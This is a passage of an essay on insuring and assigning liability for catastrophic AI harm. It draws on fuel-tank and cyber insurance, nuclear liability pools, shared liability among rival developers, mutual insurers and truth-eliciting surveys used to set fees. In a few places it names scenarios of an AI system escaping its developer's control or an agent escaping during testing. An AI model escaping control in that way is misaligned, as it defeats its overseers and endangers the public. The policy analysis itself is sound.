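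*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) uses data on petrol stations to test whether basing premiums on risk reduces accidents. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Some states set up public funds that helped owners meet the requirement, without charging more for riskier tanks. When a state closed its fund and owners had to turn to private insurers, costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent. In one state, this meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and a saving of more than $400m. Leaks fell because insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. The version of the paper published in 2011 drew on 14 years of site-level data.

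The study compares risk-priced insurance with public cover that did not depend on risk, so it supports the contrast between the last two rows of the table above. It does not show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. The avoided leaks would have cost roughly $130,000 each. An insurer can learn a tank's age and construction from a form, but an AI developer's care is much harder to observe.

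Insurance may still work better than other rules when firms are small. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak did too little because small owners could declare bankruptcy, and that owners ignored requirements to manage their risks well. An insurer's requirements are harder to ignore when owners cannot open without insurance.

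### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely, because the technology changes quickly and one fault can affect thousands of customers at once. Insurers judge their pricing by the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, and usually aim for 40–60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3bn in insured losses and the WannaCry attack about $60m, but the American industry's loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their prices. Trout attributes the higher loss ratio to criminals exploiting public anxiety and the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to earlier levels.

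These figures show that insurers charged enough in total, but not that insurance made anyone more careful. In the running example, an insurer that charged every firm a flat $10bn would exactly cover its expected claims while every firm stayed at basic care. Cyber insurers have also protected themselves by excluding many catastrophic losses or setting low limits for them.

Accounts differ on whether these insurers improved their customers' security. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so underwriters could price the risk but not make customers reduce it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is more positive about recent years. It reports that insurers once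 relied on long annual questionnaires, but some now scan customers' systems continuously, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the information. Insurers have also come to agree on several security measures that customers must adopt.

Trout also describes how some insurers made it harder for customers to prevent further attacks. After an attack, these insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurers' expected payments. Disclosure laws limited the practice by reducing what could be hidden. An AI insurer would face the same choice between using lawyers to limit payments and helping its customer prevent further harm. Strict liability would make the lawyers less useful, since victims would not have to prove negligence.

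### Will insurers price AI safety?

In a 2025 article, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to set AI premiums in a way that encourages firms to reduce safety risks. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have found it hard to measure how well a particular company protects itself and have relied heavily on simple facts such as its size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI developers to be at least as hard to assess.

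Trout accepts much of this in his reply, which the Institute for Law & AI republished in January 2026. He agrees that an unregulated market will not be enough, and that insurers may prefer legal manoeuvres to improving safety. But he thinks insurers could succeed if they tested AI systems repeatedly, required a minimum safety standard, and shared data about incidents. He also wants laws that require transparency and assign liability for catastrophes without proof of negligence. He is optimistic partly because an insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to look for weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear power station.

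The closer the firm's options are in total cost, the more precise the insurer's estimates must be. In the running example, high care saves the firm only $0.5bn compared with moderate care. If the insurer doubled its estimate of the risk only for high care, from a 0.05% chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, it would charge $1bn and the saving would disappear. If it overestimated the risk by the same factor at every level of care, the firm would still choose high care, because the gap between the premiums would grow. Knowing how much each precaution reduces the risk is therefore more important for the insurer than knowing the overall risk. Tests might show how much some precautions help, but estimating the risk of an unprecedented event is a separate difficulty.

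Trout falls back on the argument that even crude premiums would limit how much of a dangerous activity firms do. If premiums depend only on how widely a developer deploys its systems, it will think harder before expanding deployment. For example, if the firm with $200bn had to buy full cover at a flat $10bn, it would shut down the earlier system that earned only $3bn a year, leaving society $7bn a year better off.

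However, a flat $10bn premium would also shut down a system that earned $7bn, even though running it under high care would bring society a net benefit of $1.5bn. A firm whose system earned $50bn would pay the premium, keep running the system, and take only basic care. The flat premium would thus have the least effect on the care taken by the most profitable developers, which may also have the most capable systems.

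This narrows the disagreement considerably. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction is about whether premiums will reward individual firms for being safer, and neither the cyber loss ratios nor Trout's argument about activity refutes it. The fuel-tank study shows that insurers can reward safer firms when the precaution is easy to see. Trout's case for AI insurance depends on creating an institution that can see much more than today's insurers do.

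### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI risk in 2026 is unintentional. Companies hold general liability, professional and cyber policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may owe money for losses they never priced. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, call this "silent coverage". They warn that past claims will be a poor guide to future ones, because the length of tasks that AI systems can do alone doubles about every four months. More than 80% of business deployments also depend on three model providers, so one fault could cause many claims at once.

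Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. According to CSIS, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. Many of these filings only give an insurer the option to exclude AI at the next renewal. They also mainly concern companies that use AI, not the developers whose models might cause a catastrophe.

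Some specialist insurers now sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Beazley asks customers about their AI governance before covering them, and Munich Re has done its own tests on a mortgage-screening system that it insures. Both are small examples of what Trout hopes to see. But CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover, which is 0.03% of the loss in the running example.

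Anthropic disclosed a similar gap as it prepared to sell shares to the public, in the investor prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The company warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It said that existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

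In their prospectuses, companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But insurance can fall short even in ordinary lawsuits. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5bn copyright settlement. The company has also promised to compensate some other parties for their losses, with no upper limit.

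A law that simply ordered developers to buy several billion dollars of catastrophe cover would therefore require a product that ordinary insurers do not sell. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think business policies for AI systems could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. For the largest risks, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, they expect new institutions to provide the cover, possibly including a mutual owned by the developers, with the government paying for losses beyond what the mutual could bear.

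## Nuclear pools, shared liability and mutual insurers

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of cover in the 1950s. Insurers were reluctant to cover reactors, and power companies hesitated to build them without affordable insurance. To address this and ensure that accident victims would be compensated, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. As Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the law limited what the industry could owe and set up a way to pay claims up to that limit.

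### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for an accident

The victims of a reactor accident might sue the operator, the company that designed the reactor, the builder or the maker of a faulty valve. Channelling places all the liability on one party, in this case the operator. Most countries with nuclear power do this by law. In the United States a victim can still sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance pays on behalf of anyone a court holds liable, so the financial result is the same.

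Channelling liability to the operator lets insurers offer more cover. Suppose they are willing to lose $500m on one accident. If victims could sue four companies and each bought its own policy, the insurers could offer only $125m to each. With a single policy they can offer the full $500m. But a valve maker that can't be sued has less reason to test its valves, so the operator has to insist on testing when it buys them.

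Operators pay for accidents in two layers. The first is private insurance of $500m for each site, which the operator buys from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5m a site. ANI's *Insurance* page describes the $500m as a lifetime limit for the site.

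Operators pay nothing into the second layer until an accident somewhere in the country causes more than $500m of damage. Every operator must then pay up to about $158m for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. The charge is the same for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, according to the research service of Congress (CRS, 2025).

| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
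| Insurance of the damaged site | $500m | $0.5bn |
| All operators, $158m for each of 95 reactors | $15.0bn | $15.5bn |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on all operators | $0.75bn | $16.3bn |

The operators owe nothing beyond the last line. Congress has promised only to consider whether the victims need more.

The money from the second layer would also arrive slowly. Federal regulations (eCFR) limit the charge to $24.7m per reactor a year, so the whole industry would pay about $2.3bn a year and take more than six years to pay the full amount. Each operator must prove every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit, a deposit of government securities, or accounts that show enough cash. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf, claim its property as security for the debt, and suspend its licence.

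No accident has yet reached the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and they later settled a lawsuit over economic losses. They paid about $71m in all, roughly half of the $140m then available in the first layer.

### Safer plants or subsidised ones

The limit on liability is a subsidy. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100bn. The expected harm is $10m a year. Insurers and operators together would pay at most $16.3bn, so they bear about $1.6m of the expected harm and the public bears the other $8.4m. The probability and size of the accident are invented, but the public bears part of the cost of any accident above $16.3bn.

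The Act also gives the operator very little financial reason to prevent such an accident. An operator with one reactor would owe about $166m, including the surcharge, after a meltdown at its own reactor or anyone else's. Its expected payment for its own accidents is therefore under $17,000 a year. The risk of losing the reactor itself is a much stronger incentive. If the reactor was worth $5bn, the expected loss would be another $500,000 a year, even without any liability law.

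Only the first layer charges riskier plants more. ANI's nuclear engineers inspect each plant and give it an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that this rating correlates with the NRC's own reports and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private, which suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones. But the whole premium averages only $1.5m, so the surcharge is small compared with the cost of running a nuclear plant, and it may not have changed what any operator did. Charges under the second layer don't depend on safety. Trout criticises America's oil spill fund for the same reason, because the flat tax on each barrel that pays for it doesn't reward anyone for preventing a spill.

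The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded after Three Mile Island, is a more likely reason that plants became safer. Its inspectors visit plants and spread good practice. When one power company ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout (2024) describes this case in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* and attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the public trust that all operators share, and the constant threat of government action. None of these is a payment under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurance did help in another way, since Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers operators' own property, requires its members to join INPO.

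The Act's effect is hard to isolate because it covered every large American reactor, and the government also licensed and inspected all of them. The Act probably did more to get plants built and victims paid than to make plants safer. NRC staff were describing financial protection when they praised the law as an "effective and balanced framework". The limit has also proved durable. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the NRC advised Congress that year to renew the law for ten years instead of the usual twenty, because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactor. Congress renewed it until the end of 2065.

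### Trout's case for copying the structure

Trout's 2024 paper proposes similar rules for what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable up to a fixed limit, even without proof of negligence, and would have to carry insurance.

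He puts liability on the developer because it can usually prevent such an accident at the lowest cost. Users have less influence over a system that acts on its own and know less about it than the developer does. This argument is convincing when an agent escapes during testing, but less so when a customer switches off a model's safeguards to save money, because channelling would free the customer from liability. The developer would have to forbid this in its contracts and find out when customers did it anyway.

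Trout also gives a reason for compulsory insurance that applies even to rich developers. If the leading developer is the one that most underestimates the danger, insurance replaces a loss its managers consider unlikely with a premium they must pay this year. Insurers also tend to charge more when they are uncertain about a risk.

The fixed limit is the weakest part of the proposal. Trout argues that a firm's liability is already limited to what it can pay, so a legal limit well above that amount, backed by insurance, would be an improvement. He also suggests that beyond about $200bn, larger potential losses no longer make developers more careful. In the running example, however, a firm with that much at stake takes only basic care. Trout would be right if having $200bn at stake were enough to make developers buy every useful precaution, but nobody has measured whether it is.

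The nuclear record also suggests that insurers alone will not supply such sums. Trout notes in a later article that, adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957. Nearly all of the $16.3bn comes from the operators.

### When rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, called "shared residual liability". The firm that causes a catastrophe would pay first, and the other frontier developers would pay what it cannot. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the customers of a failed competitor.

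Suppose the industry consists of five firms with $200bn each, and one of them causes the $1,000bn catastrophe. That firm and its four rivals each pay $200bn, so the victims recover all their losses instead of the fifth they would have recovered from the first alone.

But the risky firm still has only its own $200bn at stake. High care would cost it $5bn a year and save it $1.9bn in expected losses, a net cost of $3.1bn. Moderate care would cost it a net $0.8bn. It therefore still chooses basic care. Its rivals, however, would now gain if it took more care. Each would save $1.9bn a year in expected payments if the risky firm took high care, and $1.2bn if it took moderate care.

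One rival would therefore gain by covering the $0.8bn that moderate care costs the risky firm. For high care to be worth paying for, at least two rivals must act together, because one would save only $1.9bn by spending $3.1bn. Even then, two rivals would gain more by paying for moderate care:

| Rivals acting together | Their net gain from moderate care | Their net gain from high care | What they would pay for |
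|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0.4bn | −$1.2bn | Moderate care |
| Two | $1.6bn | $0.7bn | Moderate care |
| Three | $2.8bn | $2.6bn | Moderate care |
| Four | $4.0bn | $4.5bn | High care |

The risky firm and the rivals that join it want the same level of care as society only if all four rivals join, because otherwise the group bears only part of the harm. If one rival moves first and pays for moderate care, high care becomes harder to obtain. Going from moderate to high care would cost the risky firm another $2.3bn net and save each rival only $0.7bn, so all four rivals would have to contribute.

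Instead of cash, the rivals could offer engineers or safety tools, or agree on common practices and outside audits. In practice each firm would also be a risk to the others. If all five take basic care, each expects to lose $10bn a year, of which $8bn comes from its rivals' accidents. If all five take high care, each spends $5bn and expects to lose $0.5bn, so an agreement to take high care is worth $4.5bn a year to each firm. However, a firm that secretly broke the agreement while the others kept it would gain $3.1bn a year, so the agreement depends on firms checking up on one another. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects them to do this.

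Friedman considers the objection that a firm will be less careful if others share its losses. His main answer is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before anyone else pays. Its incentives are then no weaker than they are today, when the public bears the shortfall, but the shortfall falls instead on companies that understand the technology and can put pressure on the firm. He even regards any remaining moral hazard as useful, because it gives rivals more reason to watch the firm.

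That answer is sound only if the firm pays first. Friedman would sometimes let the firm survive, for the same reasons he would rescue a valuable laboratory, and its rivals might then start paying once a judgment exceeded a fixed sum. If the firm in the example could lose only $100bn, moderate care would save it $0.6bn a year instead of $1.2bn. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan to the firm and denying the firm government grants. The loan would restore much of the incentive to take care if the firm later earned enough to repay it.

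The scheme also depends on the underlying liability rules. If courts rarely hold the first firm liable, its rivals will rarely have to pay a shortfall and will have little reason to monitor it.

### Free-riding among the watchers

Monitoring a rival costs money, and the benefit goes to every firm that would have shared the liability. Suppose inspections costing $3bn a year would keep the risky firm at high care. Its four rivals would together save $7.6bn, which is more than the inspections cost. But each rival would save only $1.9bn, so none would pay for the inspections alone, and each would prefer the other three to pay.

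The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), using the case of partners who divide what they produce together and cannot observe each other's effort. A partner who works harder does all of the extra work but receives only a share of what it produces. All the partners would work the right amount only if each received the whole of every extra dollar, which is impossible when they divide that dollar among themselves.

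The same arithmetic applies when firms divide a loss. Let *H* be the total harm and *s*<sub>i</sub> the share that firm *i* pays. If firm *i* lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p* by watching the other firms, society saves Δ*p* · *H* and the firm saves *s*<sub>i</sub> · Δ*p* · *H*. The firm has the right incentive only if *s*<sub>i</sub> is 1. With five equal firms it is 0.2, and it falls as more firms join. Adding firms therefore makes more money available to victims but gives each firm less reason to watch the others.

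Holmström's solution is for an outsider to penalise every member of the team when the joint result falls short, and to keep the money. Each of the five firms would then owe $1,000bn after a catastrophe, or $5,000bn in total. Each has only $200bn, so the threat of the full penalty would not be credible.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the same pattern in preparations for responding to AI emergencies. AI developers and others invest too little in preparing because they bear the costs of their investment while the benefits are spread widely. He proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent coordinating bodies, and cites nuclear safety as one of his models.

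Nuclear operators dealt with free-riding by making contributions unavoidable. A company that wants insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) has to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so it cannot leave the others to pay for inspections. Free-riders would also be easier to notice in an AI industry with five large firms than in one with fifty.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

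*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes that the frontier developers own a mutual insurer. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool their safety research. The paper argues that ordinary liability will not be enough, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

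Dattani and Kvist founded the AI insurance start-up where Trout works, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. All three therefore have a commercial interest in how AI developers are insured.

Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer, in 1752, when the city's wooden houses stood close together and often burned. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The comparison with AI firms is apt in one respect, since a fire in one house threatened the neighbours, who therefore had a reason to care how it was built.

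The main fault in Friedman's scheme is that it does not change the risky firm's own stake. A mutual could correct this. Suppose the five firms' mutual covers the $800bn that any one of them could not pay, and charges each member according to its care. The risky firm's costs then match society's, as they would under any insurance that covers the full harm and is priced by risk, so the firm chooses high care without payments from its rivals.

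This works only if the mutual can tell how careful each member is. Trout thinks a mutual is more likely to manage this than an ordinary insurer, because its members understand the technology and could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies lend theirs to their industry's own organizations. He also expects a mutual to charge less than insurance companies would if the government made them offer the cover jointly, since a mutual returns any surplus to its members.

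Peer review of incidents would be especially useful after an event like the Medicare breach of June 2026. A court would decide who owed money to whom, while engineers from other developers could look for the fault that let the agent in and check whether their own agents shared it. The mutual could then require every member to fix it.

Pooled research addresses a problem that even perfect strict liability left unsolved. In the earlier example, a $2bn research programme would lower each of five firms' yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Under shared liability, a firm with $200bn would save $0.2bn by using the results itself and another $0.8bn if its four rivals used them too. Once it had the results, it would have a strong reason to give them away, as Friedman hopes. The firm still would not pay for the programme alone, but a mutual could make every member contribute.

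A mutual's members have a common interest in safety only up to the amount they could jointly lose. If each of the five members had $100bn, they could jointly lose $500bn, and a moderate level of care would minimise their joint costs. Each member would also want strict inspections for the others and lenient ones for itself, so the staff who set premiums would need some protection from the members who employ them.

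### Collusion and trade secrets

Rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to charge more or to compete less. American antitrust law forbids many such agreements, but judges assess others under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would pass this test. He would write an antitrust exemption into the law that creates shared liability to remove doubt.

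If taking high care delays a launch, five firms that agree to delay together don't have to worry about losing their market to each other. The delay may prevent a catastrophe, but it also lets them keep selling older products without new competition. An antitrust exemption could safely cover inspections, standards and incident reports. For joint delays, Congress could require approval from a public agency that had reviewed the evidence of danger.

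Members might also collude to keep incidents quiet, since a scandal at one firm hurts the reputation of all. The nuclear industry keeps its safety scores private, which probably makes plant managers more candid with inspectors but prevents the public from seeing which plants did badly. INPO's power in the dismissal case came partly from its willingness to go to the NRC, so an AI mutual would have less leverage over its members if it had no regulator to turn to.

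Developers will also object that inspectors from rival firms could learn how to copy their models. Nuclear operators had less to fear, because they mostly sold electricity in different places and did not compete through secret technology. Friedman points out that large American law firms compete with each other and still insure through mutuals, but those mutuals do not need to understand an unreleased product. An AI mutual could reduce the risk by using permanent staff for the most sensitive inspections, as ANI does, and calling on members' engineers only after an incident. It would then lose some of the expertise that makes a mutual attractive.

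### Newcomers and careful firms

Shared liability makes it riskier to enter the industry. If a start-up worth $20bn joined the five large firms while they all took basic care, it would have about a 5% chance each year of losing everything because of a firm it may never have dealt with, a risk few investors would accept.

Friedman would set each firm's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, so a small newcomer would owe little. The nuclear rules also take size into account. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the second layer, and a group of small reactors on one site can count as a single reactor. Such rules help newcomers but reduce safety somewhat if a small developer can build a dangerous system.

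If AI firms had to join a mutual, its existing members could keep a competitor out of the market by refusing to insure it. Trout suggests regulating a monopoly insurer's premiums. An AI law would also need to give newcomers a right to join on fair terms, or another way to buy cover.

The scheme may also punish firms that are already careful. Suppose one firm takes high care while its four rivals take basic care, and each firm earns $12bn a year before paying for care and accidents. The careful firm pays $5bn for care and expects to pay $0.1bn for its own accidents and $8bn for its rivals' accidents. It loses $1.1bn a year and closes. A firm taking basic care in its place would make a profit of $2bn.

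A formula that rewarded care would reverse this. If taking high care halved the firm's share of its rivals' losses, the firm would pay $4bn for them instead of $8bn and earn a profit of $2.9bn, more than it could by being careless. But shares based on computing power, model size or revenue mostly reflect a firm's size, so a developer could move from basic to high care without changing its share. The reward also shrinks as rivals become more careful. Once all four take high care, the firm expects to pay only $0.4bn for their accidents, so halving its share saves it $0.2bn, far less than its own care costs.

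Making a careful firm pay for somebody else's accident is always unfair. But Friedman's scheme addresses who should bear the loss once the responsible firm has nothing left. If other firms don't bear it, the victims will, and they had even less power to prevent the accident.

### A loss that bankrupts everyone

In the example, the victims recover their $1,000bn only because all five firms hand over everything they own. That would leave nobody to pay for a second catastrophe, and customers might lose AI systems they depend on. A government would be tempted to rescue the whole industry. If the firms expected a rescue, they would have less reason to watch each other.

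The firms might also be unable to pay. If three-quarters of each firm's $200bn consisted of expected profits, and those profits disappeared because governments or customers turned against the whole industry after the catastrophe, the five together could pay only $250bn, a quarter of the harm. Unequal shares of liability would cause another shortfall. If Friedman's formula made the riskiest rival responsible for 40% of the $800bn, it would owe $320bn but could pay only $200bn.

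The nuclear scheme avoids mass bankruptcy by keeping each operator's payment small and spreading it over several years. Paying $200bn on the same schedule would take more than six years at about $31bn a year. The firms could pay this only if they stayed in business and kept earning, so victims' compensation would depend on the success of the industry that had harmed them. Nuclear operators must also prove in advance that they can pay, and although a bank may well issue a letter of credit for $158m, none could issue one for $200bn.

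## Setting a price when there is no loss record

Insurers, mutuals and formulas for sharing losses among rivals all need an estimate of how likely each firm is to cause a catastrophe. Car insurers base theirs on millions of past claims. AI insurers lack reliable data on past incidents, according to EconoFact, an economics website, and there are no past claims for a $1,000bn catastrophe. The firm knows most about its own risk and gains by understating it. In the running example, a firm that takes basic care has a 1% yearly probability of causing a catastrophe. If it persuades its insurer that the probability is 0.1%, full cover costs it $1bn a year instead of $10bn.

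The usual way to get honest forecasts is to pay people according to what happens. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability *q* loses *q*² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − *q*)² if it does. If she really believes the probability is *p*, she expects to lose

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she does best to say what she believes. But after a global catastrophe she may not be alive to pay or be in any position to care. Only the second term then matters to her, and it is smallest when *q* is zero. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about experts and pandemics: rewards due after a disaster do not motivate anyone.

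Even for a disaster that everyone expects to survive, the incentive to report honestly is tiny. With $1m at stake, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses an extra $81 on average, while the firm saves $9bn in premiums by making the same false report.

### A fee for each training run

Trout proposed a way around this in his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks. The government would charge AI developers a fee to indemnify them, which means promising to pay for the disasters they cause. Every developer training a model above a certain level of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join and pay the fee for each training run.

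A government agency would first estimate how much damage various disasters would do. It would then survey experts at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, about how likely each disaster is within a given period for a model of a given size. If the experts put the chance of a $1,000bn catastrophe at 1%, the fee for that risk would be $10bn. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey.

Most respondents would be independent experts, but any developer that wanted to train a new frontier model would also have to take part. The agency could leave a developer's answer out when calculating that developer's fee, to remove its motive for understating the risk. Trout thinks this would be cheaper than inspecting every developer. It would also let developers share what their private knowledge implies about the risk without revealing that knowledge. America's nuclear indemnity fees, by contrast,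 depended only on a plant's power output.

If the agency asks experts only about models of a given size, the fee does little to reward care, because two developers training equally large models pay the same amount however careful they are. Suppose five firms take basic care and each pays $10bn. If one of them switches to high care at a cost of $5bn, the average probability falls from 1% to 0.81% and every firm's fee falls by $1.9bn, so the careful firm spends more than it saves. To reward it properly, the agency would have to ask about each developer separately, and the experts would need to know how each one behaves, which outsiders cannot easily see.

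Leaving out a firm's own answer discards the best-informed opinion about that firm and gives every developer a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risk. If the agency averages 100 answers, a developer that says 10% when it believes 1% adds $0.9bn to each rival's fee. Trout considers this incentive useful because it would undermine any pact among developers to give low answers. But it replaces one incentive to answer dishonestly with another. The agency could instead use the median, which one extreme answer hardly moves.

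Trout's alternative is to count every answer and pay respondents enough for honesty that lying would lose them money. In the same survey, a developer that answered zero instead of 1% would cut its fee by $100m. The payment for honesty would have to exceed that, and the agency would need some way to recognise an honest answer without knowing the true one.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

For this, Trout turns to a scoring method by Drazen Prelec, a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The method gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted, even if other answers are more common overall (Prelec 2004, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*).

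The score of a respondent who chooses answer *k* is

ln(*a*<sub>k</sub> / *g*<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> ln(*r*<sub>j</sub> / *a*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *a* is the share of people who gave a particular answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *r* is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive weight.

Suppose respondents are asked whether the yearly risk is above 1%. If 30% say yes and the group predicted that 15% would, each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The second part of the formula rewards accurate predictions. A respondent who predicted 30% gets zero, and one who predicted 15% gets about −0.07 multiplied by α.

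The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose all the experts start out believing that the share who would say yes is either 20% or 60%, with equal odds. An expert who privately thinks the risk is above 1% now considers 60% more likely, and predicts that half the group will agree with her. An expert who thinks the risk is lower predicts a third. The first expert therefore expects the group's combined prediction to be too low, and expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. The second expects the same of "no". If everyone else is honest, their expected scores from the first part of the formula are:

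| What the expert believes | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is above 1% | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The risk is not above 1% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Honesty is the best choice for both of them, even for someone who thinks most people disagree with her, as long as each expects the others to be honest too. Game theorists call this a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists several assumptions that the proof needs. The respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and the group must be large. Their opinions must also be independent given the true state of affairs, which would fail if half of them had taken their estimate from the same paper.

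*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to training language models, reports that honesty may not be the best choice when there are only three respondents. The penalties can also be unlimited, because anyone who predicts that nobody will give a certain answer scores minus infinity if somebody does.

The same paper cites Prelec's warning that the reward for honesty shrinks when people already know how the group will answer, because then no answer is surprising. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. But researchers already publish large surveys of expert opinion on AI risk, and the government would reveal last year's answers whenever it announced the fees.

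Respondents can also collude, so Trout would heavily fine those who do and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. He would also keep developers to a small minority of respondents, so that everyone could expect most answers to be honest.

### What the experiments tested

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes an experiment in which 133 people said which names and terms they recognised from a list where a third of the items were invented. People with no special incentive claimed to know 20% of the invented items, and people who received ten cents for every item they said they recognised claimed to know 42%. When participants still received the ten cents but the third with the highest truth serum scores were also offered $25, the figure fell to 14%.

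This is a large effect, but the researchers had told those participants that honesty would raise their scores. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, notes that most tests of the serum did the same. Those tests show that people respond to being told that honesty will be rewarded, whether or not the formula actually rewards it. He calls the evidence for the methods themselves "sparse and weak".

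Weaver and Prelec also tried paying people by their scores without any explanation. Participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they may have learned from the payments. Overall they claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for an earlier group with no incentive and 13% for a group that had heard the promise. The smaller effect is more relevant here because a developer's economists would study the formula instead of trusting the promise.

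Repeated surveys of a few firms may work less well. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues on peer prediction, a related method that pays people when their reports help to predict someone else's. Over many rounds, the players learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee. Five developers answering the same survey every year would have a similar opportunity to coordinate, with far more money at stake.

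The results are better for experts without a stake. Atanasov and colleagues (2025), also in Lehmann's review, scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. This improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against what happened. The rule is also much easier to explain. But those forecasters did not pay a fee that depended on their answers. Lehmann assumes throughout that respondents don't care how the questioner uses the information, which is plainly false of developers.

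A truth serum might therefore lead independent experts to think harder, but the experiments give little reason to rely on it for the developers, whose private knowledge was the main reason for the survey. Honest answers can also be inaccurate, because someone who has no idea how likely a catastrophe is can honestly report a guess.

### Matching money for safety research

Trout would use the fees to help pay for safety research, which a single firm has too little reason to fund because its rivals share the benefit. Developers would choose the projects, and the government would add to their contributions by a rule called quadratic funding. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed the rule for any project that benefits many people. If contributor *i* gives *c*<sub>i</sub>, the project receives

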